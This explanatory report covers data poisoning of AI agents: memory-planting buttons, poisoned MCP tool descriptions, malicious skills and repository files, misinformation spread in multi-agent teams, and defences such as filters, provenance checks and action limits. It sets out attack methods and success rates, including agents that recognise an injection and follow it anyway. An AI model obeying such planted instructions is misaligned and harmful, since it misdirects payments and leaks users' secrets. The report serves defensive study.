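Unlike the attacks that Dash and colleagues tested, these prompts arrive as the user's own message. An assistant that treats web pages as untrusted but follows its user's instructions has no obvious reason to refuse them. If a purchasing manager clicks such a button on a bracket manufacturer's site, the resulting message looks to the assistant like the manager's own preference for that manufacturer.

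Some of these buttons arguably don't count as poisoning. Search Engine Land's *AI buttons*, by a consultant who advises food and lifestyle bloggers, argues that a visible request that the user can edit is more like a bookmark, and that only hidden instructions are manipulation. That seems fair for a button labelled "Remember this site". But someone who clicks "Summarize with AI" probably doesn't expect the assistant to favour the site in later conversations.

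### Attempts and effects

Microsoft's report counts attempts, but it doesn't give figures for how many people clicked the links or how many assistants saved the notes, and it doesn't identify any recommendation that changed as a result. It does demonstrate that one click can plant a note, using a fictional website that an assistant then lists among its saved memories as a trusted source. According to the report, the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases the researchers could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour.

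The harm in Microsoft's report is hypothetical. Its main example, which Microsoft presents as imagined, involves a fictional cloud provider. A finance chief's AI assistant recommends the provider because of a planted note, and the company commits millions to a contract.

Figures from website owners don't fill the gap. Search Engine Land reports that visitors to one food blog clicked the AI buttons on its recipe pages 5,416 times for ingredient substitutions and 745 times for summaries. The blog's visits from ChatGPT rose from 232 to 1,835 between two matching five-month periods, but it had also added written summaries to some pages, and the article doesn't compare it with similar sites that lacked buttons. The article finds no evidence that the buttons lead assistants to cite a site more often at scale. It adds that a saved note affects only the person who clicked, so a company has to influence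 each user's assistant separately.

According to TechRadar, memory poisoning has worked in demonstrations on ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot. These demonstrations prove that the products were vulnerable at the time, but not that anyone lost money as a result.

The buttons would be fairly simple to test directly. Researchers could set up matching accounts with a realistic history of conversations, click the buttons in half of them, and ask the assistant the same shopping questions in every account some weeks later. If the assistant recommended the companies more often in the accounts where the buttons were clicked, the difference would measure the effect of the saved notes.

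## Poisoned tools, code repositories and messages between agents

An agent with many tools chooses among them by reading a short written description of each one. Whoever writes a description can therefore influence the agent, even if the agent never uses that tool.

### How descriptions steer an agent

Many agents get these descriptions through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024 as a common standard for connecting tools. When an agent connects to an MCP server, the server sends each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs the tool expects. The agent's software copies all this into the model's input, next to the lists from other servers, before the model chooses a tool. Shaikh and Montaruli point out in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) that the standard doesn't limit a description's content or length.

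A tool's description can mislead an agent without giving it any instructions. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a taxonomy of MCP attacks and defences, lists tools whose descriptions claim they are the most accurate or are recommended for every task, and tools that copy a trusted tool's name and description. If the invoice agent has two tools for looking up bank details, it might choose between them based on such a claim.

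A tool's description can also contain instructions about other tools, which is what "tool poisoning" usually means. Suppose the accounts department adds a free currency converter whose description includes a rule that supplier payments must go through a certain clearing account. The bracket supplier bills in dollars, so the agent never calls the converter. But the agent has read the rule, so it may enter the clearing account's number when it pays the supplier with the company's own payment tool. The log would then show only a routine payment made with a trusted tool.

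A false result is a different fault because it reaches the agent only after the agent calls a tool. For example, a lookup can return the wrong bank account, which can happen even without an attacker. A tool can also work as described when someone approves it and change later.

False tool descriptions and false tool results need separate tests. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) took malicious instructions that earlier researchers had written for tool results and put them in tool descriptions instead. On one model, Qwen3 8B, these instructions worked 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for instructions written for descriptions. The paper's explanation is that a result is the last thing the model has read, whereas a description is one entry in a long list and has little effect unless it makes clear when it applies.

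### Tests of poisoned descriptions

In their main test, Wang and colleagues used 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools. They added a poisoned tool to a server's list, gave the agent an ordinary request and checked whether the model tried to carry out the harmful action with one of the server's legitimate tools. Across 20 model settings, the attack success rate averaged 36.5% and was highest for OpenAI's o1-mini, at 72.8%.

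The most effective attacks changed a detail of something the user had asked for, such as the recipient of an email. These worked 46.7% of the time, compared with 36.7% and 26.7% for two kinds of attack that tried to make the agent do something unrelated, such as reading a private file. This is a risk for payments, because a thief only needs to change the account number. The models almost never refused, and even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in less than 3% of cases.

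Wang and colleagues recorded only what the models tried to do. In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli, of the software company Dynatrace, ran a larger test in which the tools really ran. They combined 18 models with 12 frameworks, the software that connects a model to its tools, and tried 45 attacks on each combination. Most of the attacks aimed to steal a secret from the user's files. Overall, 22.9% succeeded, but the models differed enormously:

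| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

An attack often counted as successful if the agent merely made the call the attacker wanted. The secret was confirmed to have reached the attacker's server in 255 runs, about 2.8% of those with a clear outcome. That figure understates the danger because in about half of the successful attacks, the agent called a fake tool that recorded the call without sending anything.

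The choice of framework mattered much less than the choice of model. Attacks succeeded between 23% and 26% of the time in nine of the 12 frameworks, and no framework checked descriptions for malicious content. In four of Claude Sonnet 5's ten failures, the model called the description a prompt injection and then followed it anyway.

Newer models aren't always safer. The attack success rate rose from 21.6% for Mistral Large 2 to 43.7% for Mistral Large 3. For DeepSeek-R1, the rate was 70.9% in MCPTox but 3.6% in the later test. The later rate was identical across the nine similar frameworks, so the model may have made few working tool calls. If so, the 3.6% is weak evidence that it can resist an attack.

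Shaikh and Montaruli also cite two studies with higher rates. In one, an automated method for writing poisoned descriptions succeeded 84.2% of the time. In the other, which tested eight models, attacks on GPT-4o almost always worked. Like MCPTox, both studies counted attempted calls.

### Tools that change after approval

None of the 12 frameworks checks whether a tool's description has changed since the server last sent it. A server can therefore send an accurate description on the day the accounts department approves the tool and a poisoned one a week later.

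The same problem affects skills that users download for their agents. In June 2026, the security company AIR published a harmless-looking skill that contained a link. The skill passed every check, and AIR then changed the content behind the link (Hoppe, 2026, *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*). The checks included scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA (Constantin, 2026, *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*). AIR says the skill reached 26,000 agents, but that is its own count, and it sells security products.

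Criminals have used the same delay. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that attackers copied existing skills and later added code that steals passwords and other credentials. The security firm Zenity Labs traced 1.7 million downloads to one family of these skills. The number of victims could be much lower, since some people may have downloaded a skill before attackers added the code, and others may never have used it.

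Some marketplaces try to prevent such swaps by tying each plugin to the exact version a reviewer approved. But in September, AIR disclosed that four widely used coding agents, Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI, never checked that the code they installed matched that version, according to *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026).

### Poisoned repositories

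A repository is the collection of files that make up a software project, including its code, settings, tests and documentation. A coding agent reads many of these files before it changes anything, so an attacker who can alter them can mislead the agent, even if nobody planted a backdoor in it during training.

Many projects have a file called AGENTS.md, which contains instructions that coding agents read and follow automatically. Agents also learn from the existing code. If a project's payment functions never check the account number, an agent that writes another one may well leave out the check too. Finally, agents run the project's code, for example to test a change, so malicious code hidden in it can run with the agent's permissions.

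*Trojan Horse* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Baidu and several Chinese institutions, describes a system that hides harmful code in copies of real projects, where an agent is likely to run it during an ordinary task. The system tests each attack on the target agent and revises it after each failure. Its attacks on four coding agents succeeded more than 60% of the time on average, and those meant to plant a backdoor in the software succeeded more than 90% of the time.

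These rates are for a patient attacker. When the researchers hid the code in a random place and made only one attempt, they stole data 2.9% of the time and never managed to delete files. But an attacker can easily be patient, because they can practise on the same coding agents that everyone else uses.

The researchers collected 384 of the successful repositories and tested them on other agents and models. Data-stealing attacks developed against Claude Code worked 78.6% of the time on the other three agents, while those developed against the others worked on Claude Code only 32.3% of the time. An attacker who doesn't know which agent a company uses would therefore do best to develop attacks against the one that is hardest to fool.

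On October 22, 2026, the security company Forever Security described a real attack attempt that used an instruction file. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026), a news digest, reports that the file turned up in a Downloads folder and was meant to make OpenAI's Codex install a malicious package. The digest's Chinese edition, *AI 程式開發工具的擴充套件後門與惡意指引檔* (2026), adds that the file was an AGENTS.md disguised as ordinary engineering rules. It also directed Codex to connect to an MCP server chosen by the attacker, which could have supplied poisoned descriptions later.

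Forever Security's product blocked the package before installation, and the researchers didn't know how the file had reached the folder. Codex follows such files only in trusted folders, but the Downloads folder becomes trusted once the user has worked there.

A week later, a tampered copy of the Claude Code extension was available for about 11 hours in the marketplace of Cursor, a code editor. It gathered information about the user's computer and tried to open a remote connection to it, according to Arghire's *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (2026). This was ordinary malware delivered through an agent's add-on, and it didn't need to mislead a model, so it's a poor example of data poisoning.

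### How warnings get lost between agents

The invoice agent inherits any errors in the purchasing agent's reports, and it may also miss the signs that a claim is doubtful. Suppose the purchasing agent reads an anonymous forum post claiming that the bracket supplier has a new owner, and tells the invoice agent that "the supplier has a new owner". The invoice agent would have received the same sentence if the information had come from the official company register.

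*LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) measured how often such warning signs disappear. It uses 100 scenarios about invented subjects. In each one, several web pages repeat a claim that comes from a single weak source, such as an anonymous post whose writer admits to guessing. When the researchers asked GPT-4o directly about the sources, it recognised the weakness in 97 scenarios. But when it wrote a summary and then answered from the summary alone, it presented the claim as established in 76. Attaching GPT-4o's own verdict on the sources to the summary cut this to 3.

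Jiao and colleagues conclude that the model's judgement is lost in the handoff, but this explains only part of the result. GPT-4o presented the claim as established in 72 scenarios even when it could read the pages directly. It mostly failed to use its judgement unless somebody had asked for that judgement and passed it on. The handoff had a larger effect on GPT-4.1, which presented the claim as established in 62 scenarios when it could read the pages and in 78 after the handoff.

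An attached verdict helps only if it is correct. When a weaker model wrongly judged the sources to be independent, the models that received this verdict presented the claim as established in 159 of 164 cases.

Repetition makes models more likely to accept weak claims. When the six models that most often accepted such claims did so, 79% of their answers pointed to agreement between several sources. In a separate test, where the pages differed only in whether they cited one common origin or two independent ones, only three of 12 models (GPT-5.5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.8) changed their answers decisively. If three agents in a team read the same rumour and report it separately, a fourth may well treat their reports as three separate confirmations.

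*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) describes how an invented claim can spread through messages, agents' private memories and articles that other agents later find by searching.

Studies can overstate this spread if they count an agent's report of a teammate's error as a new error. In one experiment with teams of three agents, the measured error rate rose by 20 percentage points when every agent could see its teammates' full output. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) found that the agents were mostly reporting that a teammate had given the wrong value. The increase disappeared when the researchers counted only values that agents stated as their own.

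### Team structure and peer review

A team's structure affects how much damage one faulty agent does. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) put faulty agents into teams built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Accuracy fell by 5.5 points in teams where a senior agent compared several answers, by 10.5 in teams of equals, and by 23.7 in chains where each agent passed its work to the next.

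*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures. Teams of agents that worked separately, with no checks on their output, amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a central coordinator. These figures are for errors in the agents' traces, not wrong final answers. Central coordination improved performance on financial analysis by 80.8% over a single agent, but every team structure did worse than a single agent on step-by-step planning.

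Developers often add peer review by having agents discuss their answers. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave a false passage to some members of a three-agent team and had the team debate questions of common sense, fact and morality. No agent was trying to deceive the others. For comparison, the researchers ran the same model three times without discussion, gave the passage to the same number of runs, and took the majority answer.

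With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than the simple vote. On moral questions, debate was 7 to 12 points worse because the misinformed agent sometimes persuaded an agent that would otherwise have helped outvote it. The misinformed agent was no more persuasive than other agents that disagreed, but it disagreed more often. Other agents adopted its answer in 24–62% of cases when it spoke last and in 0–17% when it spoke first.

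Debate helped more when most of the team was misinformed, recovering up to 24 points over voting, though one of the three models often didn't benefit. Adding a dedicated reviewer that listed unsupported claims before the vote changed 2–25% of the final answers but never raised accuracy, and on moral questions it lowered the accuracy of two models by 7 or 8 points. The reviewer spoke only after the others had stated their answers, so an earlier review might do better. The researchers also chose especially misleading passages, and ordinary errors would probably do less damage.

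A deceptive agent can harm a group even when the other agents don't believe it. In *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), each agent knew only part of the facts, and the group had to piece them together. One deceptive agent led some groups to the wrong answer and made other groups less certain.

### Whether more agents mean more checking

A theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 supports the idea that more agents catch more errors. If each member of a jury is right more often than not, and their errors are independent, a majority vote becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows. For agents, independence means that when one misses a false invoice, the others are no more likely to miss it.

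Suppose each agent misses 10% of forged invoices. If the misses are independent, three agents all miss only 0.1³, or 0.1%. But suppose that in 5% of frauds the attacker has also altered the contract record, and that every agent checks the invoice against that record. All of them will then approve the invoice, however careful they are. The share of frauds that n agents miss is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1^n.

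That is 14.5% for one agent and 5.1% for three, but no number of agents can bring it below 5%.

Agents' own mistakes also overlap, even when their models come from different companies. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is roughly

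k / (1 + (k − 1)r),

where r is the average correlation between their errors. Here r was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 independent votes, and adding more judges like them could never raise this above about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, and comparing an invoice with a contract should be easier. Still, the panels were worth only 2.0 to 2.5 votes on several other tasks.

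Combining answers from copies of one model helps even less. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates. The correlation between the errors of two answers was about 0.91 when they came from the same model and 0.59 when they came from different models. By the same formula, nine answers from one model are as informative as about 1.1 independent estimates, and nine from different models as about 1.6.

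*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, so better models may not solve this problem. Majority voting can also discard a correct answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models gave the correct answer for 98.4% of questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

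A shared source can mislead every agent that reads it, even if the agents' own errors are unrelated. When all three agents in Becker and colleagues' study had read the false passage, their answers after debate were 16 to 45 points less accurate than those of a single agent that hadn't read it. A second invoice agent can therefore add a real check by reading the signed contract, even if it runs on the same model as the first, while five more agents that read only the first one's summary would add very little.

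## Detecting corrupted data and limiting its effect

A second agent that reads the signed contract helps because it has information the first agent lacked. Defences against corrupted data differ mostly in the information they need. A filter needs only the content, which it searches for signs of corruption. A provenance check needs a record of where the content came from, and cross-checking needs other sources on the same point. A limit on actions requires knowing what the agent is about to do, such as save a note or pay a new account.

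None of them deals fully with all five kinds of corrupted data:

| Defence | Inaccurate | Incomplete | Stale | Biased | Deliberately poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Catches impossible values | Catches blank fields but not absent records | Only if the record has a date | No | Catches many commands, misses most plausible lies |
| Provenance | Shows whom to ask | Rarely | Yes, if it includes dates | Can show that one source dominates | Yes, unless the attacker uses a trusted channel |
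| Cross-checking | If the sources are independent | If another source has the missing part | If current sources outnumber old ones | Not if all the sources lean the same way | If planted sources are a minority |
| Limits on actions | Cap the loss | Cap the loss | Cap the loss | Little help | Cap the loss |

Limits do little about bias because a biased agent does its harm through many small decisions, each within its permissions.

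### Routine checks for accidental defects

Companies can catch many accidental defects without AI. A validation rule is a test that software applies to each record before an agent reads it. If a clerk mistypes the bracket's price as $42.00, a rule that compares each new price with the last one paid will flag the tenfold jump. Another rule can require every contract file to state how many amendments it has, so that a missing one is noticeable. Start and end dates on price lists let software drop the expired ones.

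These rules help only if the agent stops when a record breaks one of them. The accounting agent that ran up a $50,000 bill kept trying after it encountered an obviously bad record.

Some errors pass every validation rule, so someone also has to compare a sample of records with the original documents. At an error rate of 1%, a random sample of 300 records has a 95% chance of containing at least one error. If only one record in 10,000 is wrong, a 95% chance requires a sample of about 30,000. Random audits therefore work well for measuring how often clerks mistype prices, but they will probably miss a single forged price list.

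Checking the largest payments first makes better use of the clerk's time. If 990 invoices are for $1,000 each and ten are for $100,000 each, checking those ten covers just over half of the money. The company still needs to check a random sample of the rest, because a fraudster who learns the threshold will stay below it. The sample should also include the same share of foreign invoices as of domestic ones, or it will repeat the auditors' bias.

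### Filters and false alarms

Validation rules work poorly on free text, so developers use other models to look for suspicious content. Dash and colleagues tested four detectors, all built to catch prompt injection, on their memory attacks and on harmless text. In this table, "obvious" attacks contain a command or repeat a claim, and "plausible" ones look like an ordinary fact, a past success or a step in a task:

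| Detector | All attacks caught | Obvious attacks caught | Plausible attacks caught | Harmless text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 67.7% | 84.4% | 42.5% | 1.0% |
| CommandSans | 52.3% | 68.3% | 28.3% | 45.0% |
| PIGuard | 38.3% | 51.7% | 18.3% | 0.3% |
| DataFilter | 23.0% | 28.9% | 10.7% | 53.3% |

Retraining or adapting the detectors for memory attacks helped little. PIGuard caught 47.7% of attacks afterwards, but its false alarm rate rose to 5.3%. PromptArmor caught slightly fewer attacks and raised slightly more false alarms.

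The gap can be even wider. Torres and colleagues tested PromptArmor, using an OpenAI model, against their own attacks. It caught 85% of those worded as orders but only 6% of those worded as polite requests or false facts. DataFilter caught no attacks of either kind.

PromptArmor's 1% false-alarm rate sounds low, but poisoned notes are presumably rare. Suppose a company's agents write a million notes and one in 10,000 is poisoned. At PromptArmor's rates, the results would be:

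| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 poisoned notes | 68 | 32 |
| 999,900 harmless notes | about 10,000 | about 990,000 |

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. If a person spends two minutes on each, the alarms take about 335 hours to check, and 32 poisoned notes still get through. In general, if b is the share of notes that are poisoned, t the share of poisoned notes the detector catches and f the share of harmless ones it flags, the share of alarms that are real is

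bt / (bt + (1 − b)f).

For half of the alarms to be real in this example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.007%.

Raising b is easier than lowering f that far. Suppose 5% of the notes draw on outside material such as emails and web pages, and all the poisoned notes are among them. If the company screens only those 50,000 notes, it gets about 500 false alarms instead of 10,000, and 12% of the alarms are real. To do this, the company needs to know where each note came from.

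### Whether a filter can recognise a false fact

Perhaps no filter can detect plausible false facts by reading the text. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested this on an agent memory system that his company develops. He used 120 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark about a user's past conversations, and had a model write three false exchanges for each question. In one, the assistant tells a user who has 20 Spotify playlists that they have 15. The exchanges contained no commands, and the model wrote each set in one attempt, without tailoring it to get past the filter.

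The 360 false exchanges made up 1.2% of the stored text. They cut the agent's accuracy from 85% to 30%, and the system's filter rejected none of them. Yet on a separate benchmark of hidden instructions, the same filter caught 83.2%, while flagging 3.5% of harmless sentences that contained suspicious-sounding words. (The paper's abstract pairs the 83.2% with a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, which belongs to a simpler version that caught 62%.)

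Karunanidhi argues that a better filter of this kind wouldn't help. The sentence about 15 playlists is false, but nothing else about it is suspicious. To detect the error, a filter would need the correct number, and if that were available, the agent wouldn't need the memory.

Making a filter stricter can stop more attacks, but it can also block more legitimate actions. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) tested a model that scored stored records from 0 to 100 for malice. At a threshold that let every legitimate action through, 25.9% of attacks succeeded. A stricter threshold cut this to 3.7% but blocked two-thirds of the legitimate actions. The test was small, with 81 attacks and 27 legitimate actions.

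The argument holds only for filters that see nothing but the text. In Karunanidhi's test, the true number of playlists was in the same memory, so comparing the two records would have revealed a conflict, though not which record was right. Torres and colleagues' defence, AM-Sentry, uses this kind of information. In its strictest version, a model scores each proposed note on seven points, including its source, whether it could cause harm and whether it contradicts other notes. Ordinary software combines the scores, and a second model checks whether the note has manipulated the first model. Another model screens notes again when the agent recalls them.

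Against the politely worded attacks, AM-Sentry cut the average success rate from about 60% to below 12% with three of the four models, and to 20% with Llama 3.1 8B. It typically lowered the similarity between the models' answers and the correct ones by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the attackers didn't know about the defence, and the researchers chose its scoring weights by intuition. Someone who knew that AM-Sentry rates internal email as more trustworthy than external email would try to send the false note from a colleague's account.

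### Keeping and using provenance

Records of provenance, or where data came from, are useful even when nobody suspects an attack, because a company can use them to find which document to check and which other records came from the same place. In May 2025, security agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand published *AI Data Security*, joint guidance on protecting the data that AI systems learn from and use. It recommends tracking provenance, using cryptographic hashes to detect changed files, and digitally signing authorised revisions. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the code.

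These measures would reveal that someone had edited the bracket price list after the purchasing manager signed it, but not that the manager had signed a list with a typing error or that a genuine supplier had sent a false claim.

An agent's memory system can also use provenance to decide which notes the agent sees. Karunanidhi's system scores each note by adding up several terms, mainly its similarity to the question and the trust level of its source. A note from the user's own conversations has a trust level of 0.7 and one from outside has 0. An outside note therefore ranks above a trusted one if its advantage in similarity is more than

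0.7 × weight on trust ÷ weight on similarity.

With the weights the company shipped, 0.15 and 0.60, that comes to 0.175. The planted notes reused the wording of the questions, which gave them an advantage of 0.32, so the defence had no measurable effect. Changing the weights to 0.35 and 0.45 raised the required advantage to 0.54, and accuracy partly recovered. Karunanidhi then tried the new weights on two more sets of notes:

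| Notes from outside sources | Accuracy without provenance ranking | Accuracy with the new weights |
|---|---|---|
| Planted notes only | 30.0% | 47.5% |
| Planted notes and harmless, irrelevant ones | 31.7% | 70.0% |
| The notes that held the correct answers, with no attack | 85.8% | 4.2% |

Hiding the irrelevant notes probably made the questions easier, which would inflate the 70% figure. In the last row, which is the most important, the new weights hid every outside note, including the ones the agent needed, so the agent usually said it didn't know. That is safer than a false answer, but an attacker who only wants to disable the agent would still succeed.

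This would be a serious flaw in an invoice agent, because most genuine news about a supplier comes from the supplier. If the bracket company emails a price cut, an agent that never sees outside notes will keep checking invoices against the old price.

Karunanidhi suggests a quota instead, which would reserve a limited number of places for outside notes regardless of their scores. He hasn't built it, and his figures show that choosing its size would be hard. The agent read 15 notes per question, three of them (20%) planted. A quota of three would have changed nothing, while a quota of one would have kept out two planted notes but might still have given the remaining place to the third instead of a genuine outside note.

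The experiment also shows why a low attack success rate isn't enough to recommend a defence: a memory that returns nothing would have a low rate too, but it would be useless to the agent. Karunanidhi therefore measures how much of its original accuracy the agent keeps, with and without an attack.

### Asking each source separately

If an agent reads ten documents together, one planted document can influence how it interprets the other nine. Several defences avoid this by having the model answer from each document separately and then combining the answers.

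Suppose the agent looks up the bracket's price in ten documents and takes the most common answer. If seven genuine documents list $4.20, three planted ones can't change the result. The attack is easier when the genuine documents disagree. If five list this year's price and two list last year's, three planted documents listing last year's price force a tie. The right answer is safe only if its lead among the genuine documents is larger than the number of planted ones.

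Most answers are sentences, which are harder to count. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) extracted keywords from each answer, kept those that appeared in enough answers, and had the model write a final answer from them. They tested the method on questions about current events, using Mistral 7B, a small model, and ten retrieved passages. Without an attack, the method answered 71% of the questions correctly, compared with 69% for a system that read all the passages together.

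They also proved that 38% of the answers would stay correct whatever an attacker wrote in one of the ten passages. Accuracy stayed at 72% under the attacks they tried, far above that guaranteed minimum. The guaranteed share shrinks as an attacker plants more passages, and it reaches zero at five of ten. The method took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as reading all the passages at once, depending on the task and the version.

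*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) looks for contradictions instead of shared keywords. A second model compares the answers drawn from each pair of documents, and software keeps the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another. If two sets are equally large, it keeps the one whose documents the search engine ranked higher, on the assumption that high rankings are harder for an attacker to get. When the researchers hid an instruction in the top result, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on current-events questions fell from 77% to 49% without the defence and from 76% to 70% with it.

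If the second model never misjudged a contradiction, the method would work as long as fewer than half the documents were planted. Allowing for realistic errors, the proof holds only if at most a fifth are planted, the errors are rare, and the number of documents is large. It therefore gives little assurance for a search that returns ten documents.

Another approach compares groups of documents. Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, convert every possible group of a given size into a vector and look for the tightest cluster that contains more than half of the groups. This works if most groups contain no planted document. If K is the number of documents, e the number planted and n the group size, the condition is

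C(K − e, n) > ½ C(K, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Ten documents form 45 pairs. With two planted, 28 pairs are clean, which is a majority, but with three planted, only 21 are. Pairs therefore tolerate two planted documents in ten, and by the same calculation groups of three tolerate only one.

In one test with a fifth of the retrieved texts poisoned, the method answered 71% of questions correctly and gave the attacker's answer to 1%. The proof covers only how far planted texts can move the combined vector, so it doesn't guarantee that the final answer is right.

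*ShieldRAG* (2026) filters the documents, drafts possible answers from the rest, and then searches again for new evidence about each answer. The extra search could help when the first one returns mostly planted text, but the tests didn't include attackers who revise their documents after seeing the system's final answers.

Methods based on agreement can't help when every retrieved text is planted, as was nearly the case in Zou and colleagues' experiments, or when nobody honest has written about the subject, as with the invented Apollo-9 fitness tracker. They can also make an agent less accurate when one document is supposed to overrule the others. If the contract, the price list and eight old invoices all list $4.20, an agent that follows the majority will use that price and ignore the one amendment that grants a 5% discount. These methods suit general facts that many independent sources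 report, but to find a contract price, the agent needs to know which document takes precedence.

### Limiting what the agent can do

All the methods above are meant to identify which data the agent should believe. The main alternative is to accept that the agent will sometimes believe false data and restrict what it can do as a result. For example, a rule that the agent may not pay a new account without approval applies whether the email announcing the account is real or forged, however convincing the forgery is.

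In their taxonomy for NIST, Vassilev and colleagues recommend designing systems on the assumption that prompt injection is possible whenever a model reads untrusted input. In December 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection the way they can eliminate SQL injection. It advised them to limit the harm prompt injection can do.

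Louck worked out such a rule in detail for agents with memory. Every record gets a trust label based on the channel it arrived through, whatever its text claims. The hard part is keeping the label accurate, because an untrusted claim can lose its origin in three ways:

- The agent can rewrite a fraudster's email as its own note.
- A trusted tool can repeat text that it received from the fraudster.
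- Several planted records can look like independent confirmation.

In Louck's system, each note or tool output inherits the lowest trust level of anything it draws on. The system never treats repetition among untrusted records as confirmation.

When the invoice agent tries to pay, software checks where the account number came from. If it came from an untrusted record, two independent trusted sources, such as the company's supplier register and the bank, must confirm it before the payment goes ahead. If they don't, a person must approve the payment. The approval covers only one payment, to that account and for that amount, so a fraudster can't reuse it.

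Louck compared this rule with other defences on eight models:

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Attacks with a disguised origin that succeeded | Confirmed legitimate actions allowed | Unconfirmed legitimate actions allowed automatically |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Scoring the content | 0% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Tracing how a record was derived | 0% | 47% | 100% | 0% |
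| Louck's rule | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The zeros follow largely from the assumptions. The rule blocks any action that lacks a trust label, two trusted confirmations or a person's approval, and the test attackers couldn't forge the label or obtain the confirmations. Louck also wrote the benchmark and the versions of the rival defences. More persuasively, the rule blocked all 1,152 attempts based on four attack methods that other researchers had published, which succeeded 38.2% of the time against undefended agents. Software also checked every state of a simplified model of the system and found no way to bypass the rule, but this proof also assumes that the labels are correct.

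The drawback, shown in the last column, is that every legitimate action based on an unconfirmed outside claim has to wait for a person. Confirmation by trusted sources keeps these delays manageable. When Louck removed that option, the share of tasks the agents completed fell from 96% to 77%. Requiring three sources instead of two would give more protection but send more actions to a person.

The extra work seems reasonable for an accounts department. If it pays 1,000 invoices a month and 3% involve a new or changed account that trusted sources haven't confirmed, someone has to approve 30 payments a month. But that person might approve them out of habit, or check an account by calling a phone number that the fraudster planted.

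Limits still require a company to judge which channels to trust and which actions could do serious harm. But it can usually make those judgements in advance, instead of having to check whether the claims in each email are true.

Louck's rule doesn't prevent all harm. A false note can still influence the agent's answers, so an agent could recommend the wrong supplier to a manager who then signs the contract. The rule also treats the company's own records as trusted, so if a clerk mistypes an account number in the ledger, the payment goes through without a check. And because the rule checks whether a value came from untrusted records, it would seemingly allow an account number that a backdoored model produced from its own weights.

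Simple caps cover some of these gaps because they apply whatever the cause of an error. Suppose the payment software sends no more than $5,000 in total to accounts that the company first used within the past 30 days, unless a person approves more. Without that approval, a mistyped account number, a backdoor and a forged email can together cost the company at most $5,000 in that time. However, a new supplier with a genuine invoice for $100,000 has to wait until someone checks it.

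## Financial losses and damage to reputation

A payment cap limits how much a company can lose, but it doesn't tell the company how much to expect to lose. That depends on four numbers: the chance p that corrupted data reaches the agent in a given year, the chance a that the agent acts on it at each opportunity, the cost c of each act, and the number n of opportunities before somebody notices:

expected loss per year = p × a × c × n.

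### One forged account number

Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that a fraudster copies the bracket supplier's invoice, changes the account number and emails it to the invoice agent. For a, the company can borrow the rate of about 60% that Torres and colleagues found for planted memories, which is probably too high for most agents. The invoice is for $2,100 and the fraudster sends it once, so the expected loss is

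0.1 × 0.6 × $2,100 × 1 = $126 a year.

Now suppose the email claims that the supplier has changed banks, and the agent saves the new account number in its supplier record. The real supplier bills $2,100 every week. When it sends reminders, the agent looks at its own records and replies that it has paid. Nobody picks up the phone for 13 weeks. The expected loss is

0.1 × 0.6 × $2,100 × 13 = $1,638 a year.

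Only n has changed. These figures are averages over many years, including years in which no forgery arrives. If a forgery arrives and the agent uses the false record every time that year, the company sends $27,300 to the fraudster and still owes the supplier the same amount.

On average, the agent sends the fraudster about eight of the 13 payments, whether it decides afresh each week or makes the same decision every time and so sends all 13 or none. The second seems more likely, because the agent reads the same note each week and its record of the first payment makes the next one look normal.

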